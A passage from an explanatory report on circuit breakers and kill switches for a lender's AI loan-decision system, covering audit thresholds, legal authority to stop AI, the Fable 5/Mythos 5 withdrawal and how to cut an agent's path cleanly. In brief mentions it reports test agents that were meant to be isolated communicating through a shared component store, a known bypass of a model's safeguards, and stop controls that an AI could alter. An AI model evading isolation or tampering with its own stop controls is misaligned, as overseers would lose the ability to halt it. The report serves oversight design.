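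Research on China is divided. Hu and Ming (2025), in *When Do Circuit Breakers Stabilize Markets?*, find that the halts increased volatility. In their model, breakers calm mild shocks and worsen severe ones. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also find that volatility rose, and that prices adjusted to news more slowly. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* uses intraday prices and finds no magnet effect between the two limits. With only four days of the rule to study, researchers can't settle the question from China alone. The American data make a magnet effect likely, though it may not have been large enough to explain China's collapse.

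The magnet effect mostly does not apply to a loan system whose breaker is triggered by audits. The effect requires traders who can see how close the limit is, fear being unable to trade, and move the index when they respond. Loan applicants cannot see the lender's audit total, and applying sooner does not make an underwriter overturn more decisions.

A published limit on volume or total spending carries a risk that a limit on errors does not, because people may rush to apply before the limit is reached. Suppose a lender announced that its AI stops when applications exceed 2,000 a day. Mortgage brokers who saw the number approaching 2,000 would hurry to submit their clients' forms, and the rush would trip the breaker. Benefit claimants might do the same on a rumour that payments were about to stop.

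The lender's own underwriters can both see the audit total and change it. When the total stands at 7.5, one more overturned decision trips the breaker and sends them up to 1,200 new files a day. An underwriter auditing a borderline case then has a reason to uphold the decision. This would push the total away from the threshold, the opposite of a magnet effect, and hide a real fault. The lender can reduce this incentive by not showing auditors the total. It should also remeasure the normal overturn rate after the breaker goes live, because a rate measured when audits had no consequences may be misleading, as old price records are for an exchange.

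Chen's advice on measurement applies here better than the magnet effect does. Vereckey reports that Chen wants regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped functioning, rather than rely on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of that as the index neared the limit in March 2020, when American breakers tripped four times in ten days. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* likewise finds that a halt based on volatility has milder side effects than one based on the price level. The lender's equivalent of the price is its refusal rate. It can rise for good reasons, such as a recession, and in the fraud example it didn't move at all while wrongful refusals in one group more than doubled. If the refusal rate changes, the lender should look at some files before deciding whether to trip the breaker.

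### Automatic or human

Knight lost about $10 million a minute, too fast for any committee to decide what to do. In 45 minutes the lender's AI decides about 38 applications, and a fault that raises the overturn rate from 2% to 5% causes roughly one more wrong decision among them. A false trip leaves 720 people waiting after one day. It is therefore worth having someone spend an hour checking whether the audit total rose because of the AI or because a new underwriter is unusually strict.

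But people may also fail to act, as Knight's staff did when they received 97 emails. The lender can guard against this by using both CUSUM thresholds. When the total passes 5, the lender's software calls a named person, who may trip the breaker or investigate. When the total passes 8, the breaker trips automatically. By the simple formula, the lender can expect about six false calls a year and one false automatic trip every 3.4 years.

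This arrangement also gives people less time when the fault is worse. With the fault that raises overturned decisions to 5%, the total takes about 184 audits, most of a working day, to climb from 5 to 8. If underwriters overturned half of all decisions, as they might with the income fault, the climb would take about seven audits, or a quarter of an hour.

Audits stop over the weekend, but the AI decides about 3,100 applications between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. During those hours the lender has to rely on automated checks of error counts, known test cases and input drift. If recorded incomes suddenly drop to a twelfth of their previous level, no innocent explanation justifies waiting until Monday, so the drift check should trip the breaker at once. A slow change in the mix of applicants can wait for someone to review it.

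## Who may order the removal

When the lender's audit total passes 5, its software calls a named person, who may trip the breaker or investigate. Tripping it takes a way to disconnect the model and the authority to do so, and a firm can easily give these to different people. The engineer on call has the password to the routing software but may fear losing their job for shutting down the firm's loan business. The head of lending could give the order but wouldn't know which setting to change. If an outside provider supplies the model, the provider or its government can also remove it without asking the lender.

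### What has stopped harmful systems

Perez tried to measure whether people more often lack the means or the authority to stop an AI system that does harm. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and set 80 aside to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had registered in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

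In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241 something did:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A regulator or government ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical mechanism inside the system | 32 |

A built-in switch therefore accounts for only 13% of the stops. The database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include a firm that quietly stops a bad model before anyone notices, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four out of five breakers fail. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal that came after the harm was complete.

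He found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents. In 340, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In 506, nobody had the legal authority to stop it, and in the other 126 the necessary technology was missing. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges didn't halt it, and no other body had the job of doing so.

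The split between authority and technology is the least secure part of the study. In 80% of incidents, the two models' codings matched on what stopped the system, but they matched on feasibility in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.32 for feasibility. The codings often differed for companies that could have switched off their own systems but had no duty to do so. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents, mostly hard ones, on which the models' codings had matched, and changed his coding of five.

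The result depends even more on a coding rule that counts harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as a lack of authority, on the ground that victims mainly need a legal duty to remove the material. The rule had settled disagreements in 78 cases. When Perez counted those as lacking technology instead, the share lacking authority fell from 80% to 68%. But the models had already applied the rule in their own coding, and Claude gave it as a reason in 331 of the 506 cases lacking authority. Without those 331, authority was missing in 175 of the remaining 301 cases, a much smaller majority of 58%.

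Most of these 506 cases are a poor guide to the lender's problem, because they concern systems that nobody had the legal power to stop or to make the operator stop. A lender is free to stop using its own model, so it is more likely to end up among the 340, with a switch that no one used.

The balance also changes with the type of system. Authority was missing in 87% of cases where the system only returns an output, but in 14% of cases where it acts on its own. Perez treats this breakdown as exploratory, and the models were least consistent when judging autonomy. Still, it suggests that a lender with an agent that starts payments should worry more about whether it can technically stop the agent.

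### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those apply to systems already in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean statute and Vietnam's AI law. None of the forty settles who may authorize a return to service. Under the Korean statute, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, a condition that a wrongly refused loan would rarely meet.

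The EU AI Act treats the scoring of individuals for credit as a high-risk use. It divides the work of stopping such a system among the provider, the deployer and the national regulator, which it calls the market surveillance authority:

- Article 14(4)(e): the provider must build the system so that the deployer's staff can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
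- Article 20: a provider with reason to consider that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers.
- Article 26(5): a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used according to its instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay.
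- Article 79: a regulator that finds a non-compliant system presents a risk must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the regulator must restrict or withdraw the system itself.

No public authority may press the stop button that Article 14 requires. A regulator has to act through Article 79, and the lender's AI decides about 25,000 applications in 15 working days. So the deployer's own duty under Article 26(5) matters most in an emergency.

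That duty has a gap, because it concerns the risk that remains when the deployer follows the provider's instructions. In the income fault, the lender feeds monthly figures into a field meant for annual ones, which presumably breaks the instructions. Read literally, Article 26(5) might not require the lender to suspend the AI, although suspending it would plainly be right.

Perez objects instead that the deployer judges for itself whether it has "reason to consider" a risk, usually without being able to inspect the model. The lender's audits would narrow that discretion, because once the running total has passed 5 and the software has called someone, the lender would struggle to tell a regulator that it had no reason to suspect anything.

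A lender that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. A lender that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it, or puts its own name on it, generally takes over the provider's duties under Article 25. The original supplier must then cooperate with the lender and give it reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that these obligations under the Act are meant for certifying the system rather than stopping it. The duty to act can therefore pass to a lender that is less able than the supplier to fix the fault.

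Under the Act as adopted, these provisions apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Articles 14, 20 and 26, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. An EU lender should therefore confirm which date binds it, but waiting until then to set up its breaker would be unwise.

Vietnam's law has been in force since March 1, 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he surveyed. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies may require a temporary suspension when necessary. Financial firms have 18 months to make their existing systems comply, but under Article 35 the state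 may suspend one of these sooner if it determines that the system risks serious harm, even if no incident has occurred and the firm hasn't admitted a problem.

India's central bank gives more detail on arrangements inside the firm. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) is a draft for banks, other lenders and credit information companies. Paragraph 60 calls for ways to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, "including kill-switch arrangements". Paragraph 43 adds that continuity plans should cover a model that becomes unavailable, degrades or fails, and should include a fallback such as manual work or a substitute. Together, these paragraphs come close to describing a circuit breaker, because they cover both stopping the model and continuing the work afterwards. The draft also holds lenders accountable for the results of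 models they buy, but it doesn't specify who may use the kill switch. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026), the bank released the text on June 24, 2026 and took comments until July 24. The draft uses "should" throughout, so even a final version with similar wording would leave firms considerable discretion.

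American banks have less guidance. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk with a new text (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve). Duffus and May (2026) explain in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* that the new text is nonbinding and excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. If the lender were an American bank, the guidance could cover a conventional scoring model but not an agent that reads payslips and writes to applicants. Regulators still expect the bank to control the agent through its own risk management, but the exclusion leaves the bank to decide who may switch the agent off.

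### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, many firms learned that they didn't control whether their AI stayed on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

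The June 12 order to bar foreign nationals was an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department, and it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. The lender would have received 75 applications in that time.

The government didn't publish the directive. It cited a demonstrated way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so. The models stayed off during the dispute.

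Customers had no say in the decision and little protection from it. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, describes British users losing access without warning. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the consequences. Running the model in a British data centre wouldn't have prevented this, because the provider can still disconnect it there.

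Access came back in stages. By June 26 the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass, the government validated it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Perez approves of this sequence because hardly any law on stopping AI provides for returning a system to service. But the government's check concerned the bypass, so a lender would still have had to find out whether the model handled loan applications as before with the new classifier.

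The lender can always stop sending applications to a model, whoever owns it, but can't make a provider keep the model running. Mondaq's suggestions include using older models, which governments have less reason to withdraw, and arranging a second provider in advance.

The opposite problem arises when a vendor runs the whole decision service, including the letters and payments, because the lender may then be unable to stop it. Duffus and May warn that a named owner inside a bank has no real authority unless the vendor's contract grants it, and that older software contracts typically don't. The contract should let the lender halt decisions immediately and require the vendor to carry out the order at any hour. Duffus and May would also require the vendor to report incidents promptly, give notice when it changes the model, and pass on complaints that suggest trouble with the AI. If the vendor's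 system is an agent, the vendor may not be able to stop it alone either. Perez counts six places where someone can halt an agent, and different firms often control them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give government shutdown orders a firmer legal basis. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, where it was sent after its introduction in July. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million the year before. The lender's own scoring model would fall far below these thresholds, but a large provider's model might meet them.

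After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the provider to slow or shut down its system, and a provider that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The provider could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. A lender would know more than it did in June about who could shut down its provider's model, but no more about how long the model would be unavailable.

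### How many banks have a switch

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks and employs both Duffus and May. The headline misstates the result. The survey asked bankers to name the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols while 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of the two.

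A banker could name kill switches as the weakest area because the bank has none, or because its switch, though tested, is slightly weaker than everything else. A banker whose bank has no switch may have picked reporting instead. The survey shows that bankers are uneasy about these two areas, but it can't show how many banks lack a switch.

In a survey that asked about this more directly, the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals were at organizations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. Kiteworks is also a vendor, and it asked about agents rather than scoring models, but it was right to ask about testing. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a switch nobody has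 tested in production isn't a control. He also wants the bank to rehearse who has the authority, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who notifies the regulator and the customer.

Duffus and May write that a bank's switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't turn off a failing system because the business would stop too. In the lender's case, authority to trip the breaker is of little use to someone who knows that no underwriter is ready to take the files.

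### The case against a single switch

Britain's House of Commons has debated a national version of the switch. In *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the Labour MP proposed giving ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes safeguards that most existing laws lack. The government would have to give as much notice as possible to operators, who could challenge the decision in the High Court. Operators would have to hold regular drills and, after an incident, put mitigation and monitoring in place before resuming.

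Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and calls them a "vital safety net" in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September 2026. According to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use or build it. In October it tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats.

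The government's reason doesn't apply to a lender. A model that people abroad can still use remains a danger to Britain, but an AI stops deciding a lender's loans once that lender stops using it, even if others still do.

The risk of collateral damage does apply. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that a large organization runs many connected models and services. Shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. The lender might use one set of credentials for loan scoring, fraud checks and customer messages. Revoking them would stop the bad refusals, but also the fraud checks on payments the lender still has to make. The executive would instead revoke one agent's access to one system and leave everything else running.

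Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, makes a similar case in American Banker. He wants banks to slow a system down first, then constrain it, then add human review, and only then stop it, rather than rely on "a single red button".

Both are right that a bank needs narrower options. But whoever orders a narrow stop needs the authority to do so and must know how far the fault extends. Under the income fault, if the AI's share of applications were halved, it would still refuse nearly 600 people a day. Knight Capital's engineers tried a targeted repair before they understood the problem and spread the fault to seven more servers. Whoever is on duty should therefore be free to stop all automated loan decisions first and narrow the stop once someone has found the cause. Separate credentials for lending would let them do that without affecting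 the fraud checks.

### Dividing the authority inside the lender

One person should be able to trip the breaker without asking anyone. During office hours, a mistaken trip does little harm if someone catches it quickly, because about 50 applications arrive each hour and the underwriters can decide 60. The queue builds overnight. If a committee has to approve the removal and takes a day to meet, the AI will decide another 1,200 applications in the meantime. With the fault that raises the overturn rate from 2% to 5%, about 36 more of those decisions than usual will be wrong, and with the income fault the number will be far higher.

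The choice of person matters because some managers have a reason to hesitate. A trip sends the head of underwriting's team more files than it can handle, and it costs the head of lending a day's sales. The main power should go to a risk officer whose workload and bonus depend on neither. The lender could divide the rest as follows, with time limits to suit its own staffing:

| Who | What they may do alone | What else they must do |
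|---|---|---|
| Risk officer on duty, day or night | Trip the breaker for one product or for all loans | Record the time and the evidence, then call the head of underwriting and the compliance officer |
| Engineer on call | Trip it if an automated check has failed, or if the risk officer doesn't answer within ten minutes | Preserve the model version and its records |
| Head of underwriting | Trip it | Start the fallback and the hold |
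| Compliance officer | Trip it on a court's or regulator's order | Confirm that the order is genuine; inform the provider, the regulator and the board's risk committee |
| Head of lending | Ask for an urgent review | Leave the trip in place until the review ends |
| Provider | Withdraw its own model | Give the notice that the contract requires |
| Review panel | Decide within one working day whether the trip was justified | Exclude anyone who built the model or earns commission on loans |

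Nobody in the table may turn the AI back on alone. The people who must be told about a removal learn of it afterward, because if the risk officer had to reach the compliance officer first, a missed phone call would block the removal. The website also needs to change within minutes, since it still promises applicants an answer in ten minutes.

Giving several people the power to order a removal makes it easier for an impostor to use it. Perez warns that someone can hijack a system that obeys any plausible order to stop. A caller who claims to be from the regulator could halt the lender's business for a day. The compliance officer should call the regulator back on a number the lender already has. If the lender uses an agent, the check on who may give the order must run outside the agent's control.

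The risk officer also needs protection when a trip turns out to be false. The lender can expect about six false calls a year, and an officer reprimanded after the first will probably wait for the automatic trip at 8 the next time. With the milder fault, the audits needed to reach 8 usually run into the next working day, and the AI makes about 1,100 more decisions in the meantime.

The law does little to protect this officer. California and Connecticut protect certain safety staff at frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but those laws don't cover a risk officer at a lender, so the lender has to write the protection into its own rules. Railways offer a reasonable test, because a passenger who pulls the emergency alarm commits an offence only if they had no reasonable cause. Likewise, a false trip shouldn't affect the officer's pay, bonus or promotion if the evidence at the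 time gave reasonable cause for it, but the protection doesn't cover someone who trips the breaker to settle a grudge.

The panel should judge the officer on the record made at the time, before anyone knew whether the AI was sound. It should also review the calls after which the officer decided not to trip the breaker. Otherwise only the people who use it have to explain themselves, and staff will soon learn that leaving it alone is safer.

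## Where to cut the path and what keeps running

When the risk officer trips the breaker, the easiest thing for software to disconnect is a single component, such as the scoring model. But the lender needs to stop all the scores, letters, contracts and payments that follow from the faulty model's decisions. An engineer can confirm within seconds that a component has stopped, because it no longer responds. Confirming that the whole process has stopped may take hours, because someone has to check that no letters or payments based on those decisions are still going out. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a dashboard may show no activity while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions.

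### Six places to halt an agent

The six places where Perez says someone can halt an AI agent differ in what they stop and in who controls them:

| Place | What a halt there achieves | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | Software may carry out instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's program loses access to, say, the payment system | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route | Deployer |
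| The server that runs the program | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | In principle, the model cannot run | Existing export controls cover buying chips, not using them | Chip maker or regulator |
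| The power supply | The equipment stops | Messages and payments already sent; the cut may also corrupt logs | Utility or data centre |

None of these halts reverses what the agent has already done elsewhere. The list also isn't complete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test communicated through a shared store of software components, and Perez counts that store as another place to intervene. A lender's agents may similarly share a task list, so if the lender stops one agent, another may pick up its unfinished tasks.

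A lender that buys its model usually controls only the connections to tools and the server that runs the program. Disconnecting the tools and stopping the server is enough to prevent new actions, because the program can't retry a payment once it has stopped running.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on August 20, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organizations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC also recommends keeping the agent's program separate from the model's servers where possible, which gives the lender a link it can cut. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

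Wherever the lender makes the cut, the stop must rest on controls that the AI system cannot alter.

### Three cuts in the lender's path

If the AI is only a scoring model, the lender can block the score, bypass the model or stop its decisions from taking effect.

Blocking the score takes one change, but the decision rule then acts without a score. Bypassing the model is safer. In a bypass, the routing software sends each new application to an underwriter or into the hold before the scoring step, so the decision rule never receives an incomplete case.

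The routing software also needs a safe default. Perez describes process plants in which equipment moves towards a safe state when it loses power or signal. Likewise, the lender's router should send applications into the hold if it can't read the breaker's setting. A network fault would then delay about 50 applications an hour, which is better than letting a faulty AI decide them.

Neither blocking nor bypassing affects decisions the AI has already made. The lender has to stop execution to catch those, so that no letter, contract or payment goes out. Stopping execution is a poor choice on its own, because the AI would go on making 1,200 decisions a day and someone in a hurry might later release them all. The lender should therefore bypass the model and stop execution together.

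A benefit agency has to be more careful about stopping execution, because the same software may send monthly payments to people who qualified years ago. Stopping it would cut off their income, so the agency needs to be able to hold only the payments that follow from recent AI decisions.

### Work in progress

The average number of cases at any stage equals the number that enter it each hour multiplied by the average number of hours they stay there. Suppose the lender's AI handles 50 applications an hour and approves half of them, and letters wait half an hour before they go out. Approved applicants take a day on average to sign or decline, and 20 sign each hour. The payment software then waits 90 minutes before it acts.

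| Stage | Cases entering per hour | Average wait | Cases in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided, letter not sent | 50 | 30 minutes | 25 |
| Offer sent, applicant hasn't answered | 25 | 24 hours | 600 |
| Signed, payment instruction not sent | 20 | 90 minutes | 30 |

Bypassing the model affects none of these 655 cases. If the lender does nothing else, 25 more letters go out in the next half hour and 30 more payments in the next 90 minutes. Under the income fault, nearly all of those letters would be wrongful refusals.

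### A payment that has already left

An action's commit point is the moment after which the lender can no longer recall it and can only take another action to counter it. An email passes its commit point when it leaves the lender's mail server. A payment's commit point depends on the payment system's rules, which the lender should find out before an emergency.

Suppose a borrower signs for a $9,000 loan at 12:35 p.m. At 2:05 the payment software instructs the lender's bank to send the money, and at 2:07 the breaker trips. The model stops within seconds, but the payment is still in progress.

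Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still stoppable. If the lender's bank sends payments in a batch at 3:00, the lender has 53 minutes to withdraw this payment. If the bank pays instantly, the borrower already has the money and the lender can only ask for it back. An underwriter should read the file before the lender asks, because the loan is probably sound even under the fault that raises overturned decisions to 5%, and the lender may have to honour the contract anyway.

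The execution software also starts the repayment schedule. If the lender withdraws the payment but leaves the schedule running, it will collect instalments on money the borrower never received. If the lender instead switches off all the execution software at 2:07, the borrower may receive $9,000 with no schedule for repaying it.

The lender could also pay twice if the trip cuts the connection after the bank accepts the instruction but before its confirmation arrives. The lender's records would show the payment as unconfirmed. An underwriter might then approve the file the next morning and send the payment again, and the borrower would receive $18,000. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*, an engineering article, describes the same problem for a travel booking that fails partway through, where a customer who tries again may book every part of the journey twice.

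The usual protection is to give each payment a reference number that stays the same however often someone sends it. The bank can then recognize the second instruction as a duplicate and ignore it. This works only if the bank checks for duplicates and the underwriters' software reuses the number that the automated path created, so the lender should test both.

### Finishing or undoing half-done work

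Database researchers worked on a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction that runs for hours can tie up records that shorter transactions need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a series of smaller transactions, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, with other work allowed in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole series finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If the series stops after step *j*, the full sequence is

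> *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

where each *C* counters the *T* with the same number. For the lender, *T*₁ might set aside the money and *T*₂ issue the contract. If the breaker trips at that point, *C*₂ cancels the contract and *C*₁ releases the money.

Compensation can't undo every effect of a step, because other people can see and act on the result as soon as the step finishes. Suppose the lender reports a new loan to a credit bureau, and another bank refuses the borrower a mortgage because of it. The lender can withdraw its report, but it can't withdraw the other bank's refusal. It should therefore leave the steps it can't reliably compensate until last. For example, it should set up the repayment schedule before it sends the money, because cancelling a schedule is easier than recovering a payment.

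The saga method prevents loans from staying half-finished, but the lender still has to choose between draining and aborting. Draining means admitting no new cases and letting those in progress finish, while aborting means stopping them and running the compensations. Draining is sensible when a provider withdraws a model that was working properly. When the model's judgment is at fault, draining would send out 25 suspect letters and 30 suspect payments, but aborting would cancel 30 signed loans, most of which are sound.

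With so few cases, the lender can pause them and have underwriters check each one. At 60 files an hour, the team would finish all 55 in 55 minutes. Checking the 600 open offers would take ten working hours, and what the lender owes those applicants depends on which commitments survive. The cut is clean as long as the lender releases no money on a newly signed loan until someone has checked the file.

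### Delays before payment

The lender can pause those 30 payments only because its software waits 90 minutes before sending them. Without a delay, a stop may come too late. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells investments faster than their owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the sales is slow, costly and incomplete.

But 90 minutes is short compared with the roughly 2.3 days the lender needs, on average, to detect the milder fault with a CUSUM threshold of 8. With a three-day delay, the lender would usually still be able to stop the affected payments, but at any moment 1,440 borrowers would be waiting for their money, nearly all of them with sound loans.

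It would be better to lengthen the delay only when there is some evidence of a fault. When the software calls the risk officer because the audit total has passed 5, it could also pause payments while the officer investigates. An hour's investigation would delay about 20 borrowers, so six false calls a year would make about 120 borrowers wait up to an hour longer. That is a small inconvenience in return for holding the money until the officer has investigated. The officer should first check mortgage payouts due that day.

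OpenAI has a comparable rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, according to Gulf News. The activity should pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

### Cutting only part of the path

The lender may be able to remove the AI from just one product, region or type of decision if it has a reliable way to sort the cases. Anthropic lacked one when the US government told it to bar foreign nationals. Suppose a supplier of income data serves only one region and starts sending wrong figures. The lender can select the affected applications by the supplier's name, which its software records at intake. It shouldn't select them by income, because those figures are wrong.

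A lender could also stop the AI's refusals and let its approvals continue. The AI normally refuses 600 applications a day. If underwriters take over those cases, they can decide 480 a day, and the queue grows by 120 a day instead of 720. A benefit agency might similarly stop automatic terminations and let renewals continue, since wrongly ending a payment can leave someone without food.

The narrower cut is safe only if the fault makes applicants look worse than they are. The income fault does, because someone the AI approves on a twelfth of their income would presumably qualify on all of it. But that fault makes the AI refuse nearly everyone, so the underwriters would still receive almost all 1,200 applications and the narrower cut would save them little work. It is more useful when a fault causes a modest number of wrongful refusals.

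Stopping only the AI's refusals would be a mistake if, say, a supplier mixed up applicants' records. The AI would then refuse some people who could repay and approve others who couldn't, and the bad loans would still go out.

Underwriters might also lean towards refusal, because they would know that the AI would have refused every file in front of them, and Perez notes that people tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. The lender could mix in some files that the AI would approve, but reviewing each one takes time that another applicant needs.

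Early complaints may all concern car loans only because car dealers complain quickly, while the same bad data affects every product. The officer should therefore keep the AI stopped for every product, not just car loans, until someone knows the cause. Underwriters should audit a sample from each class of applications before the AI decides that class again.

### Other systems that use the AI's output

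The lender may use its scores for more than loan decisions. An overnight job might raise credit limits for existing customers with good scores, a collections program might use the scores to choose whom to phone, and a marketing vendor might receive a weekly file of people to send offers to.

When new scores stop arriving, each process that uses them may fail, treat the missing score as zero or reuse the last one. Reusing the last score is the most dangerous, because nothing appears to be wrong. The overnight job could raise limits using faulty scores ten hours after the breaker tripped.

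Agents make such dependencies harder to see. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a purchasing agent whose outputs other agents come to rely on and implicitly trust. In another scenario, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions the system approved earlier, so an attacker can reach account functions that should require a new check each time.

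The agencies are worried about attackers, but the same weakness can stop a circuit breaker from working. If the payment service checks an agent's permission at 8:00 a.m. and stores the result, revoking that permission at 2:07 p.m. has no effect until the next check. The NCSC recommends short-lived credentials, which reduce the problem. If a credential expires after 15 minutes and the payment service checks the expiry time, the agent can't use it for more than 15 minutes after the breaker trips.

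The lender therefore needs a dependency map, a list of everything that uses the AI's output. For each item, the map should state how it gets the output, what it does when the output is missing and who can stop it. The lender will miss some items if it only asks staff. A log of every program that reads the score database is more reliable, but it should cover at least three months, because a quarterly job may not appear in a shorter one. The log also won't show a vendor who receives a file by email, so someone has to check outgoing files and contracts too. The lender can then withhold scores in a test copy of its systems and see what breaks.

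Outside firms must also be able to tell which requests came from the lender's AI. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the NCSC wants operators to make this as easy as possible. When the lender calls its bank at 2:10, the bank can then find the agent's instructions without searching every payment the lender sent that day.

### What to save

A careless stop can destroy records the lender needs to find the fault and review past decisions. The lender should save each application's data exactly as the model received them, because a credit report fetched again a week later may be different. It should also save the model version, scores, decision rule and cut-off, system logs, and a list of pending actions and their statuses.

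Engineers should copy an agent's working memory and unfinished requests before shutting down its server, since both may be lost in the shutdown. Cutting the power is worse because it may also damage the logs.

Few legal texts address what must be preserved when an AI system is stopped. Perez found that among proposed laws only the AI Kill Switch Act would require preserving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data after a stop order. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 require providers of human-like conversational AI to store records when they limit or stop a service because of a major security threat. Neither is aimed at ordinary credit-scoring models. A lender that rents its model can't copy the weights, so its contract should require the provider to keep the old version available for testing.

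### The order of a clean cut

The lender should stop decisions from leaving before it stops new applications from entering. If the AI makes another decision while execution is paused, nobody receives it, but every three minutes without a pause another payment instruction goes out. The full order is:

1. Pause letters, contracts and payouts that follow from the AI's decisions. Keep collecting repayments, and keep making payments that have nothing to do with the fault.
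2. Send new applications into the hold before they reach the scoring step. Check the setting on every server, because Knight Capital's technician missed one of eight. The lender should know from rehearsals how long the change takes to reach them all.
3. If the path includes an agent, revoke its access to tools and cut its connection to the model, but leave its server running for now.
4. Copy the records and the list of pending actions, then shut down the agent's server. Copying comes after the first three steps because none of them destroys records and each minute of delay risks another payment.
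5. Ask the bank about every payment instruction it hasn't confirmed. If there is a batch at 3:00, a second person should make this call while the engineers are still copying.
6. Suspend the scheduled jobs on the dependency map before the first one runs that evening, and call the vendors.
7. Have underwriters check the paused cases. Complete or reverse each one under its original reference number.
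8. Revoke the path's remaining credentials.
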